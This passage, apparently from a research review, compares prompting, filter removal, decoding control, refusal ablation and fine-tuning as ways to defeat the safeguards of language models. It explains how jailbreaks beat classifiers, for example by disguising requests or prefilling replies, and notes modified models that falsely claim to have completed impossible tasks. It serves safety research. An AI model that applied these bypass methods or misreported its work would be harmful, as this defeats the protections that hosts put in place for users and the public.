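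Wang and colleagues simulated rounding errors during unlearning and changed only the layers that mattered most for forgetting. With one unlearning method, this cut the 4-bit model's score on questions about the deleted articles from 50.1 to 28.3. But its score on the articles it was supposed to remember also fell, from 47.7 to 32.8.

Other methods look more promising. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports low memorisation of both the news articles and the novels after 4-bit rounding. The tests in *KUDA* (2026) include hazardous knowledge, which is more relevant to misuse than novels are. Its unlearning held at both 8 and 4 bits, though the 4-bit models lost some general ability. A method that survives rounding may not survive fine-tuning, so *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a shared set of tests, includes both quantization and retraining on the forgotten material.

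In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) found that 4-bit rounding restored forgotten material only under particular conditions. They simulated the rounding on low-rank corrections kept separate from the main weights of Llama-3-8B. After one kind of unlearning, accuracy on the forgotten questions rose from 2.8 to 26.2 per cent. The recovery did not appear when they merged the corrections into the model before 4-bit quantization. Their conclusion that 8-bit rounding is harmless is doubtful, because the 8-bit scores were zero even for models that had not forgotten the material. The simulation may have damaged those models.

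Unlearning is therefore a weak safeguard for open weights unless the developer has also tested the rounded versions. An attacker can round a model without harmful training data or a special prompt, and may do it only to save memory. Customers of a hosted model can't choose the number format, but hosts also quantize models to cut costs. If a host's rounding restores unlearned knowledge, customers can get it with ordinary prompts, so that recovery doesn't count as a risk added by open weights.

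## Running the model without filters

Ablation, steering and fine-tuning take some technical knowledge, but running a downloaded model without a provider's filters takes no machine-learning skill. The filters are separate programs, so the user just doesn't start them. The weights stay as the developer released them.

### What a host puts around the model

A request to a hosted model usually passes through several layers of software. The host may require an account and, for sensitive work, proof of identity. It then adds a system prompt. An input classifier may check the request before the model answers, and an output classifier may check the reply as the model produces it. The host also decides which sampling settings customers can change and whether they can write the first words of the reply.

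The system prompt can also affect how a model handles harmful requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the underlying model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but that the safety instructions in the system prompt on Anthropic's chat site improved its handling of such requests.

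Casper and colleagues say that anyone with access to a model can trivially disable its external filters, though they think releasing filters alongside the model can still be valuable. A company that runs an open model for customers can add a filter to restrict what those customers do, but the company can still run the model without it.

The model's own refusals remain, so someone running an unmodified model at home still has to get past them by prompting or tampering with the model.

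Someone who stole a model's weights could also run it without the host's filters. Anthropic (2026) judged that a highly sophisticated state attacker making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of accessing Claude Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for example by stealing its weights.

### Control over decoding

Decoding turns the model's scores into a choice of token. Whoever runs the model controls decoding and can use it to make refusals less likely without changing the weights or activations.

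Suppose a model can begin its reply in only two ways, a refusal with a score of 4 or an answer with a score of 0. At a temperature of 1, the probability of the answer is 1 / (1 + e⁴), or 1.8 per cent. At a temperature of 2, it is 1 / (1 + e²), or 11.9 per cent. The higher temperature also makes unlikely tokens more common in the rest of the reply, so the answer may contain more mistakes. A host can cap the temperature, but someone running their own copy of the model can choose any value or change the scores directly.

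The first words of a reply matter because each later token depends on them:

P(harmful answer) = P(compliant opening) × P(rest of the answer, given that opening)

If a model starts to comply with a harmful request 2 per cent of the time and then finishes the answer 80 per cent of the time, it gives a complete harmful answer 1.6 per cent of the time. If the user writes the opening of the reply, the probability rises to 80 per cent. Developers can reduce that probability by training the model to stop partway through a harmful answer. A host can also prevent users from writing the opening by accepting only complete messages from them. Kaya's tests of quantized models included requests with the reply already begun, which is realistic for open weights but not for a host that blocks such input.

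### How well filters work

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic trained its filters. The researchers wrote a "constitution" listing permitted kinds of content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden kinds, such as help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A helpful-only model then generated requests and replies of both kinds, and the researchers trained one classifier on the requests and another on the replies. The reply classifier estimates after every token whether the full reply will be harmful, so the host can stop a reply partway through.

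The main automated test consisted of attempts to get information about chemical weapons from a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, using techniques absent from the classifiers' training data. The model alone blocked 14 per cent of the attempts, and the model with both classifiers blocked 95 per cent. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations and increased the computation required by 23.7 per cent.

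Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on most requests in a field, against an earlier prototype. In an estimated 4,720 hours of work (90 per cent interval 3,242 to 7,417), nobody submitted one that answered all ten test questions in at least half the detail an unrestricted model gave. But the prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, far too much for a commercial service. The trial also revealed a fault in the surrounding software, which for a time could send users up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply.

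*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes weaknesses that later testing found in this design. Attackers could spread a harmful request across an innocent-looking text, or have the model disguise its answer so that the output classifier did not recognise it. The paper's replacement, an exchange classifier, reads the reply together with the request, which makes a disguised answer easier to recognise.

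Checking everything this way was expensive, so the researchers added a cheaper first stage. The final system starts with a linear probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations:

probability of harm = σ(*w*·*a* + *b*)

Here *a* contains the activations from every layer, training sets *w* and *b*, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. For a 27-billion-parameter model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. If the probe's score is high enough, a larger classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores.

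| Filter system | Computing cost relative to the older filters | Serious breaks found per 1,000 attempts | Share of ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers, cheaper one first | 27.8% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

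A break counted as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. The 3.5 per cent figure is a share of the compute the older filters used, not of the compute needed to run the chat model. The refusal rate of 0.050 per cent comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It counts every refusal by the filter, including correct ones, so the share of harmless requests refused can't have been higher.

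The ranking by robustness is less certain than it appears in the table. Testers found one serious break in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. That result is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as about 0.028 per 1,000, which is above the rate measured for the oldest system. The systems also protected different models, and the questions and payments changed between some of the trials. Expert testers outside the payment programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system, using automated tools and considerable effort. The fall in cost is much clearer than the improvement from the third system to the fourth.

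Getting past a filter can also make the answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues applied two of the disguising methods to harmless graduate-level science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2 per cent correctly without them, 49 per cent with one method and 32.3 per cent with the other. Someone running a model without a filter does not need to disguise anything and so avoids this loss.

### One model under two names

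In June 2026 Anthropic released two products, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of vetted organisations that defend important software. Anthropic described them as the same underlying model, with safeguards lifted in some areas for Mythos.

Fable's extra safeguards are classifiers, which Anthropic calls "separate AI systems". They look for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into another model. Anthropic's apps send a flagged request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tell the user. The developer API blocks the request unless the developer has arranged for another model to answer.

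Fable scored about the same as Mythos where the classifiers did not trigger, and about the same as Opus 4.8 where they did. In another test, Anthropic made the classifiers block replies instead of passing requests to Opus, and Fable made no progress on offensive cyber tasks, though nobody tried to evade the classifiers in that test. A separate programme that paid outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks found none in over 1,000 hours. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

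Anthropic tuned these safeguards to be cautious, so they also caught some harmless requests. It reported that they triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. That figure can't be compared directly with the 0.05 per cent refusal rate, because a session can contain many requests and the filters covered different subjects. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that, shortly after launch, asking "What is protein?" sent a user to the weaker model. The same question later received a normal answer.

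Anthropic used the same arrangement for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September, again with identical weights. It reported fewer false alarms than at Fable 5's launch. The blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 still scored 5.1 percentage points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks, because its cyber safeguards triggered on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

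Anthropic can therefore offer different customers different abilities without training another model. It also planned a version for biology researchers that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones. If Anthropic published the weights, anyone with suitable hardware could run the model without any of these classifiers and without passing a check first.

### How the layers combine

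A simple calculation shows how much a filter can matter. If *c* is the share of harmful requests that the model answers and *m* is the share of those answers that the filter misses, then

success rate = *c* × *m*

Suppose the model complies with 2 per cent of plain harmful requests, 40 per cent after demonstrations, and 95 per cent after its refusals are removed. Suppose also that the filter misses 5 per cent of harmful answers. These numbers are illustrative.

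| Version of the model and prompt | Success with the filter | Success without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, plain request | 0.1% | 2% |
| Original model, with demonstrations | 2% | 40% |
| Model with refusals removed | 4.75% | 95% |

For someone using demonstrations, removing the filter multiplies the success rate by 20, from 2 to 40 per cent. Removing refusals as well multiplies it by a further 2.4. The second step adds more percentage points, however, at 55 compared with 38 for the first. The effect of each step also depends on the order in which they are taken. For a plain request without a filter, removing refusals multiplies the success rate by 47.5, because demonstrations have not already raised it.

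The filter can also matter more than the model's own training. If a host ran the version without refusals behind this filter, 4.75 per cent of harmful requests would succeed, compared with 40 per cent for the unfiltered original model after demonstrations.

Sharma and colleagues measured something similar on a random sample of prompts from their trial with outside attackers. Attacks succeeded about 16 per cent of the time on a helpful-only model and 14 per cent on a model with ordinary safety training. Adding an input classifier cut the latter rate to 2 per cent, and adding an output classifier as well cut it to 0.5 per cent. Together, the two filters let through about 3.6 per cent of the attacks that worked on the safety-trained model, close to the 5 per cent assumed here.

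Safety training made little difference in that sample, but the attackers had written their prompts to get past a filtered system. Many had changed the wording so much that the request no longer asked for anything clearly harmful, which probably explains why even the helpful-only model had such a low rate. On plain harmful requests, safety training would probably matter much more.

The calculation's main assumption is that the filter misses the same share of answers whatever the prompt. In practice, the share could rise or fall with the prompt. A long run of harmful demonstrations gives a filter plenty to detect, and Sharma and colleagues report that many-shot jailbreaking was absent from the successful attacks on their prototype. If the filter missed only 1 per cent of answers after demonstrations, the hosted success rate would be 0.4 per cent instead of 2 per cent.

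However, a request that the model answers because it looks innocent may get past the filter for the same reason. If the filter missed half of the answers to such requests, plain requests would succeed 1 per cent of the time instead of 0.1 per cent. Attackers can also search for prompts that defeat both layers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an *International AI Safety Report* update on technical safeguards, cite research in which attacks designed to break each layer got through several layers of protection.

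The calculation also covers only one attempt. Over 50 independent attempts, a success rate of 0.1 per cent per attempt gives a 4.9 per cent chance of at least one success, and a rate of 2 per cent gives a 64 per cent chance. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, and a host can limit their number.

The effect of removing a filter also depends on the subjects it covers. The classifiers in the two Anthropic studies covered either chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, or chemical weapons alone. If a host has no filter for fraud, *m* is 100 per cent for fraud requests, and running the model privately removes no filter that would have stopped them.

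### Prompting results with and without a filter

A compliance rate measured on an unfiltered model usually overstates how often a customer of a filtered service can get harmful answers. In Dai and Patel's tests, Gemma-4-31B complied with 68.3 per cent of harmful requests when three-quarters of the 64 demonstrations were harmful. Behind a filter that missed 5 per cent of the harmful answers, the rate would be about 3.4 per cent. If removing Gemma's refusals raised unfiltered compliance to 95 per cent, weight access would add 92 percentage points to the filtered service's rate. Tampering would account for 27 of those points, and running the model without the filter would account for the rest.

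Which of these figures is relevant depends on where else the customer can get the model. Any company can host an open-weight model, so a customer blocked by one host's filter may find another host without one. The developer of a closed model such as Fable can require the same filters wherever it sells access. The best prompting baseline is therefore the least protected service that offers the model if it is open, and the developer's own filtered product if it is closed.

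## Measured differences between prompting a model and modifying it

Few studies have tried prompts and internal changes on the same model with the same test. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) did so with 74 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model Meta released in 2024. Most of its experiments concern unlearning, so the attacker tries to recover knowledge rather than to stop refusals.

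### Two kinds of attack on the same models

Che and colleagues trained 64 of the models to forget biology that someone could misuse, saving eight versions from each of eight unlearning methods. They added a 65th model that other researchers had published. The remaining nine were existing models for studying refusals. Eight had refusal training, and one had further training to comply with every request.

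The researchers used eleven attacks. Five changed only the input, either by searching automatically for text to add or by using readable prompts. The other six tampered with the model. Two altered its activations, one deleted some of its weights, and three fine-tuned it, in one case on general text unrelated to biology. Each attack had to work on every question at once, so it could not succeed by pushing the model towards the answer to a single question.

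The table shows accuracy on four-option biology questions, where random guessing gives 25 per cent. Each row after the first is the best version from one unlearning method. Representation rerouting is the technique behind circuit breaking, and TAR trains the model against simulated attacks.

| Model | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack | Tampering minus input (points) | Unlearning score |
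|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | −4 | 0.00 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 38 | 0.96 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 33 | 0.95 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 32 | 0.85 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 23 | 0.84 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 35 | 0.78 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 25 | 0.73 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 40 | 0.17 |
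| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 7 | 0.09 |

The unlearning score measures how much of the targeted knowledge a method removed without harming the rest of the model:

score = (drop in biology accuracy − drop in general ability) / (original biology accuracy − 25%)

Representation rerouting lowered biology accuracy by 44 points and general ability by about 1, so its score is 43 / 45, or 0.96. TAR resisted tampering best, but the resulting model could barely write fluent answers.

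On the original model, which still had its knowledge, tampering gained no more than the best prompt. On seven of the eight unlearned models, tampering recovered 23 to 40 points more than the best prompt. The advantage of tampering therefore came almost entirely from undoing the safeguard.

Fine-tuning was especially effective. Within 16 training steps, it recovered more than 30 points of biology accuracy for every unlearning method that had kept the model useful. A single step recovered more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. That is very little training for learning a scientific field, so the knowledge was probably still in the weights. The models in *Deep Ignorance*, which had never been trained on the material, withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning.

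The differences in the table are not yet estimates of added risk. Each input attack had to work on all the questions, so none could supply the facts that a particular question needed. A user with the right document might do much better, as the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did. The fine-tuning attacks on biology used scientific papers, which a hosted service might also accept as training data. Che and colleagues consider their tampering tests relevant to models with hosted fine-tuning too. If a provider accepted the job and the tuned model passed its checks, a customer could get some of the same gain without holding the weights.

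### Predicting prompt attacks that nobody has tried

Developers of closed models can also tamper with their own models to find out how vulnerable those models may be to new prompts. Che and colleagues tested whether the results of tampering predicted the results of attacks through prompts.

The better of two fine-tuning attacks, chosen separately for each model, matched or beat the best of five input attacks on 64 of 65 unlearned models. The UK's AI Security Institute then supplied a new input attack that most of the researchers had no access to, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65. A fine-tuning result is thus usually an upper bound on what prompts achieve, but the new attack exceeded it on 5 of the 65 models.

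An upper bound can also be far too high. The model with representation rerouting reached 66 per cent after fine-tuning, but only 28 per cent with the best prompt. A developer who relied on the fine-tuning figure would be cautious but would learn little about what customers could do.

Gentler tampering better indicated which models were more vulnerable to prompts. When altering activations, deleting weights or fine-tuning on general text recovered more knowledge from a model, input attacks tended to as well. The relationships with the Institute's attack were weaker, though they remained for deleting weights and fine-tuning on general text. Che and colleagues also used the results of four other attacks to predict how well the strongest input attack would do on each model. The correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 when all four were input attacks and 0.83 when they could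 include tampering.

This works partly because the attacks seem to exploit related weaknesses. Three patterns accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in success across all eleven attacks. But the 65 models include versions saved from the same training run, which resemble one another, so they provide less evidence than 65 unrelated models would. In the separate tests on refusals, fine-tuning again tended to beat prompts, but nine models were too few to establish a reliable correlation with the five input attacks.

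### Safeguards intact and safeguards removed

Studies of tampering often don't test prompting for comparison. Dombrowski and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI, compared the same models with and without their safeguards, and called the difference the safety gap. They tested Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion, all from 2024.

The researchers removed refusals by ablation and by fine-tuning. They used open-ended requests about biological, chemical and cyber attacks to measure compliance, and harmless multiple-choice questions in the same fields to measure knowledge. Their estimate of effective dangerous capability is the product of the two rates. The table gives the products for biology, calculated from the published rates.

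| Model | Compliance, intact | Effective capability, intact | After harmful fine-tuning | After ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2% | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3% | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18% | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3% | 0.03 | 0.68 | no result |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 74% | 0.38 | 0.23 | no result |
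| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 75% | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43% | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 20% | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 21% | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.82 |

Removing the safeguards hardly changed the models' accuracy on knowledge questions. Llama 3.1 405B answered 85 per cent of the biology questions correctly both before and after harmful fine-tuning, while its compliance rose from 3 to 80 per cent.

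Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap widens with model size, and the overall trend supports them, though it is uneven. After harmful fine-tuning, the gap is 0.53 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.49 for the 70-billion one, because the larger model already complied fairly often before fine-tuning. In the Qwen family, the ablation gap grows from 0.10 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 72 billion. About three-fifths of that growth comes from the intact models refusing more often, and the rest from the ablated models becoming more capable. A wide gap can therefore reflect more frequent refusals by the intact model as well as more dangerous knowledge.

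The product is an imperfect measure of danger. A model that complied with everything and guessed every answer would score 0.25. Dombrowski and colleagues also warn that a model may be worse at dangerous questions than at the harmless ones in the test, which would make the product too high.

The intact models received only plain requests, so the study measures

safety gap = R(safeguards removed) − R(plain request)

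whereas added risk subtracts the best that prompting or hosted fine-tuning can do. The best prompt can't do worse than a plain request, since a user can always just ask. The safety gap is therefore an upper bound on the added risk from the same modification. For Llama 3.1 8B, ablation raises the score from 0.00 to 0.73. If a good prompt persuaded the intact model to comply with 60 per cent of the requests, its score would be 0.73 × 0.6, or 0.44, and ablation would add only 0.29. The bound applies only to the modifications the researchers tried, so a better one could exceed it.

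Hosted fine-tuning might reduce the difference further. Dombrowski and colleagues also trained models on conversations in which every reply was safe. This raised the biology compliance of Llama 3.1 405B from 3 to 77 per cent. Its effective capability was 0.65, compared with 0.68 after harmful fine-tuning. Such data might pass a provider's screening, though the tuned model might fail the provider's safety tests. The researchers did not test either possibility on a hosted service.

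### The missing number for GPT-OSS-20B

The published evidence on GPT-OSS-20B covers prompting but doesn't settle the effect of modifying the model. Dai and Patel found that its compliance stayed low with up to 128 demonstrations in which the replies came from an ablated version of the same model. Reordering the demonstrations changed the compliance rate by only one or two percentage points.

After filtering, Dai and Patel had 1,492 harmful requests with replies from the ablated version, but they did not report how often it complied.

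Researchers could measure the ablated version's compliance rate in one further run, by giving it the same 1,404 test requests without demonstrations and using the same judge. If it complied with 95 per cent of them, ablation would have raised compliance by about 85 percentage points from the original's 10.3 per cent.

### Judges and test questions

Comparing a prompting result from one study with a tampering result from another does not reliably fill such gaps, because the same model can score very differently in two studies even before anyone prompts or modifies it. Without demonstrations or modification, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 33.8 per cent of harmful requests in Dai and Patel's tests and with 0 to 2 per cent in those of Dombrowski and colleagues, who used different requests and judges. That difference is about twice the 17-point increase produced by 64 demonstrations, three-quarters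 of them harmful.

Even a single judge can distort a comparison. If a model truly complies with a share *c* of requests, the judge reports

measured rate = *s* · *c* + *f* · (1 − *c*)

where *s* is the share of compliant replies that the judge recognises and *f* is the share of other replies that it wrongly counts as compliant. Suppose *c* is 50 per cent for both a prompted model and a modified one, and *s* is 90 per cent. If *f* is 5 per cent for the prompted model, its measured rate is 47.5 per cent. If the modification makes some replies incoherent and the judge counts these as compliance, *f* might be 25 per cent, which gives a measured rate of 57.5 per cent. The 10-point advantage would come entirely from the judge.

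Dai and Patel's measure is open to this error because it counts every reply that isn't a refusal as compliance. Researchers can reduce the problem by having people label a sample from each condition, or by repeating the measurement with another judge. *Steering Externalities* (2026) used a second judge and again found fewer refusals after steering in every model it tested.

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) presents pairs of replies to the same prompt in which a fine-tuned model refused and a steered version of the original model answered harmfully. The researchers chose the pairs for this contrast, so the pairs show that the two interventions can have different effects but don't measure which one causes harmful answers more often.

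### Refusals that multiple-choice tests hide

Che and colleagues and Dombrowski and colleagues both measured knowledge with questions from the same multiple-choice test. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* examined how often Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B refuse questions from that test, asking each question once with its four options and several times without them. The models almost never refused a question in multiple-choice form, even when they refused it most of the time in open-ended form.

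Llama usually refused some questions in open-ended form but answered them correctly in multiple-choice form, mainly because the multiple-choice prompt included an instruction to reply with a single letter. When the prompt listed the four options without that instruction, Llama's reply had about a 50 per cent chance of beginning like a refusal. Adding the instruction cut this to about 5 per cent.

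In Llama, the activations for multiple-choice questions had about a third as much cosine similarity to the refusal direction as those for the open-ended versions. Disabling the parts of the model that contributed most to choosing a letter raised the probability of a refusal from under 1 per cent to about 5 per cent, while disabling the same number of other parts had little effect. The disabling result did not replicate in Qwen, where the internal measurements were also much less clear.

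A multiple-choice score therefore measures knowledge reasonably well but willingness to answer poorly. A test that used only this format could miss most of the effect of ablation, because the model would rarely refuse even before ablation. It could also overstate the danger an intact model poses when users ask it open-ended questions.

The same experiment gives some support for multiplying compliance by accuracy. That calculation assumes that a model would be about as accurate on the questions it refuses as on those it answers. Both models chose the correct letter about as often on questions they refused in open-ended form as on those they didn't.

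### Damage to the model and unequal effort

Modifying a model can make it more compliant but lower the quality of its answers. Dombrowski and colleagues tested this with 100 harmless trivia questions that required written answers. Harmful fine-tuning lowered the answer quality of Llama 3.1 8B from 93 to 70 per cent, while ablation left it at 92. The 405-billion-parameter model declined less after fine-tuning, from 97 to 92 per cent. The decline in the 8B model did not show up in its multiple-choice biology score, which stayed at 73 per cent after fine-tuning.

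*Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) found that several ways of modifying the same two models produced nearly equal compliance but damaged the models' abilities to very different degrees. It also found that some modified models claimed to have completed tasks that were impossible for them. A judge that checks only for cooperation would score such a claim as a success.

It is harder to put equal effort into prompting and tampering than to test both on the same questions. TamperBench, for example, searched for the most damaging training settings but not for the best prompt. The order of demonstrations in a prompt can also affect the results. In Dai and Patel's tests with 48 harmful and 16 benign demonstrations, Gemma-4-31B complied with 68.3 per cent of requests when the harmful demonstrations came last and 72.5 per cent when the two kinds alternated. Researchers who tried only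 the first order would overstate the advantage of tampering by about 4 percentage points.

Che and colleagues made a more even comparison. Two of their input attacks used the model's gradients, and the strongest input attacks took more computation than tampering did. Tampering still recovered more knowledge from the unlearned models, so the difference is unlikely to be due to the prompts having too little computation. Better-designed prompts might still have narrowed it.

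Researchers can also underestimate tampering if they test only the kind a developer prepared for. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports that safeguards hardened against fine-tuning can fail against interventions that involve no training and take less compute.

### A fair comparison

A direct test of added risk would apply every method to one model and score each method on the same tasks. GPT-OSS-20B is a good candidate because researchers can fine-tune it both privately and on a hosted service, and demonstrations have little effect on it. Repeating the test on a model that is easier to prompt, such as Gemma-4-31B, would show whether the result depends on GPT-OSS-20B's weak response to demonstrations.

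| Arm of the experiment | What the researchers may change | What it would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | Nothing | The starting point |
| Demonstrations | The prompt, including any documents | What an ordinary customer can do |
| Hosted fine-tuning | The training data, with the provider's checks in place | What a customer gains from training |
| Ablation | One direction in the activations or weights | The effect of removing refusals without training |
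| Steering | The activations while the model runs | The effect of a push that researchers can adjust |
| Full fine-tuning | All the weights, on any data | The most that training achieves within the budget |

The researchers would also train a private copy on the hosted arm's data to show how much the provider's checks had prevented. They would need to report results for the hosted arms with and without an inference-time filter.

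Each arm should have the same budget for staff time, computing and trial runs. Even then, the result depends on how many requests the attacker wants to make. Suppose a modification costs $100 to prepare and 1 cent per request, while a long prompt needs no preparation but costs 21 cents per request. The two cost the same at 500 requests, and modification is cheaper beyond that. Researchers should therefore compare the arms at several budgets and numbers of requests.

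Researchers would develop every method on one set of requests, choose the best version in each arm, and run it once on a separate set. Otherwise, an arm with many variants could score highest partly by luck. The number of test requests limits how small a difference they can detect. They would need about 385 requests in each arm to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in compliance from 50 to 60 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Detecting a rise from 50 to 55 per cent would take about 1,560 per arm. Using the same requests in every arm could reduce these numbers, while comparing many arms would increase them.

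The researchers would need to score willingness and capability separately. To measure willingness, they would use open-ended harmful requests and at least two judges, with people blindly checking a sample from every arm. To measure capability, they would use difficult but harmless tasks that the intact model seldom refuses, and mark the answers as right or wrong. Removing refusals should raise only the willingness score. If full fine-tuning also raised the capability score, it would have made the model better at the tasks, because greater compliance could not explain that gain.

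A third score would check whether the model complied and answered correctly, for requests where both matter. Multiplying separate averages can't replace this score if a method makes the model answer more questions but get the newly answered ones wrong. Experts would have to mark the answers, and the researchers would have to keep them private. Dombrowski and colleagues similarly published their dangerous questions without answers.

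## Monitoring, recall and misuse after the weights are public

Laboratory comparisons of prompting and tampering score a model's replies. They leave out what a developer can do after someone misuses the model and how many people can use one modified copy, both of which affect how much harm results from a given compliance rate.

### What a developer can do about misuse

If a developer learns that someone has used its model to write malicious software, the developer's options depend on whether that person was a customer or had downloaded the weights.

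| The developer wants to | If it hosts the model | If the person has the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the user | It can check account records and any stored conversations | It can look for a watermark that shows which model wrote the text |
| Stop the user | It can ban the account | It can ask download sites to remove modified versions |
| Fix the weakness | It can change the model or its filters for everyone | It can publish a new version, which users may ignore |
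| Withdraw the model | It can shut the model down | It can stop distributing the files, but existing copies still work |

The options in the last column are weak. Some watermarks described by Casper and colleagues depend on the program that picks each token, so a user can switch them off. Others are part of the weights, such as an unusual response the developer trained the model to give. Tse and colleagues write that people can defeat these too, with some effort. Even an intact watermark identifies only the model, not the person using it.

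Bengio and colleagues consider removing a model from the main download sites a significant barrier to casual misuse, though a determined person can often find another copy. The sites also have to find the offending models among a very large number of files. Developers can attach conditions of use to a model, but according to Tse and colleagues, these don't reliably carry over when someone uploads a modified version.

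Tse and colleagues also suggest watching for abuse of similar hosted models to infer what people may be doing with downloaded ones. This could reveal a new type of misuse, but it would not help the developer find or stop anyone misusing a downloaded model.

A provider that hosts a model sees a customer's requests but seldom sees what the customer does with the answers, and it can act only on misuse it notices.

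Permanence also benefits legitimate users. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that a downloaded model is a dependable base that no provider can change or retire. A hospital could test such a model once and know that it will behave the same way next year, but any flaw would also remain until the hospital replaced the model.

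Some developers may want a compromise in which users run most of a model's layers and the developer keeps the rest on its own server. The developer could then still monitor use and withdraw the model. Casper and colleagues point out that the two parts must exchange data for every token, which slows the model down, and that attackers have easily reconstructed the missing part of small models when that part was small. Nobody yet knows how hard it would be to reconstruct the missing part of a large language model.

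### The cost of a long prompt and of a single edit

Someone who relies on demonstrations has to process them with every request, while someone who edits the weights pays once. If *U* people each make *n* requests, the two costs are

prompting: *U* · *n* · *L* · *p*

editing: *F*

where *L* is the number of tokens in the demonstrations, *p* is the price per token, and *F* is the cost of the edit. Everything else about running the model costs about the same either way. Editing is cheaper once the total number of requests, *U* · *n*, exceeds *F* / (*L* · *p*).

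At the prices AISI gives, a test run of 100 million tokens would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, two open-weight models from 2026. A 70,000-token prompt, about the longest that Anil and colleagues tried, would therefore cost roughly 3.2 cents with GLM-5.2 and 0.08 cents with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Arditi and colleagues' edit needed only a few dollars of computing. If an edit to one of these newer models cost $100, editing would become cheaper than prompting after about 3,100 requests with GLM-5.2 and 120,000 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures are probably too high. In long test runs, a model rereads much of the same text, and hosts often charge less for that, so a new prompt may cost several times as much per token as text in those runs.

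One person making a few hundred requests would therefore spend less on prompting, if a suitable prompt exists. But if someone publishes the edited model and 10,000 people download it and make 20 requests each, the same requests with a long prompt would cost about $6,400 in total on GLM-5.2, compared with $100 for the edit.

Even $6,400 is only 64 cents per person, so cost is unlikely to determine which method people use. People can also share prompts for free, but a host that notices a popular prompt can block it for every customer at once. A published edit keeps working for everyone who has a copy.

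### Recorded misuse of open models

The clearest evidence of harm comes from image generators. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for creating synthetic child sexual abuse material. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and has it taken down, identified 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. That count doesn't show how many of the videos came from open models, and the rise may partly reflect better detection.

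Other modified models reproduce a particular person's appearance. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt found almost 35,000 such models that anyone could download. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since late 2022, an average of about 430 times each. About 96 per cent of the models depicted women, and many were intended for making sexual images without consent. One person's modification can therefore spread widely, although a download isn't proof that someone made such an image.

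These image models differ from a language model without refusals because training on photographs of a private individual gives them a new ability to depict that person's face. A text prompt alone could not supply the face, though a service that accepts photographs can get it from the user.

The evidence for language models is thinner. Casper and colleagues mention thousands of open text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards, and some tuned for malicious tasks. Researchers and ordinary users also download such models, so the number of models is weak evidence of harm. Tech Against Terrorism, which works to stop terrorists exploiting technology, has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI provided practical help. They involved at least 11 tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. The published totals do not separate open models from hosted ones, or show whether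 the attacks would have happened without AI.

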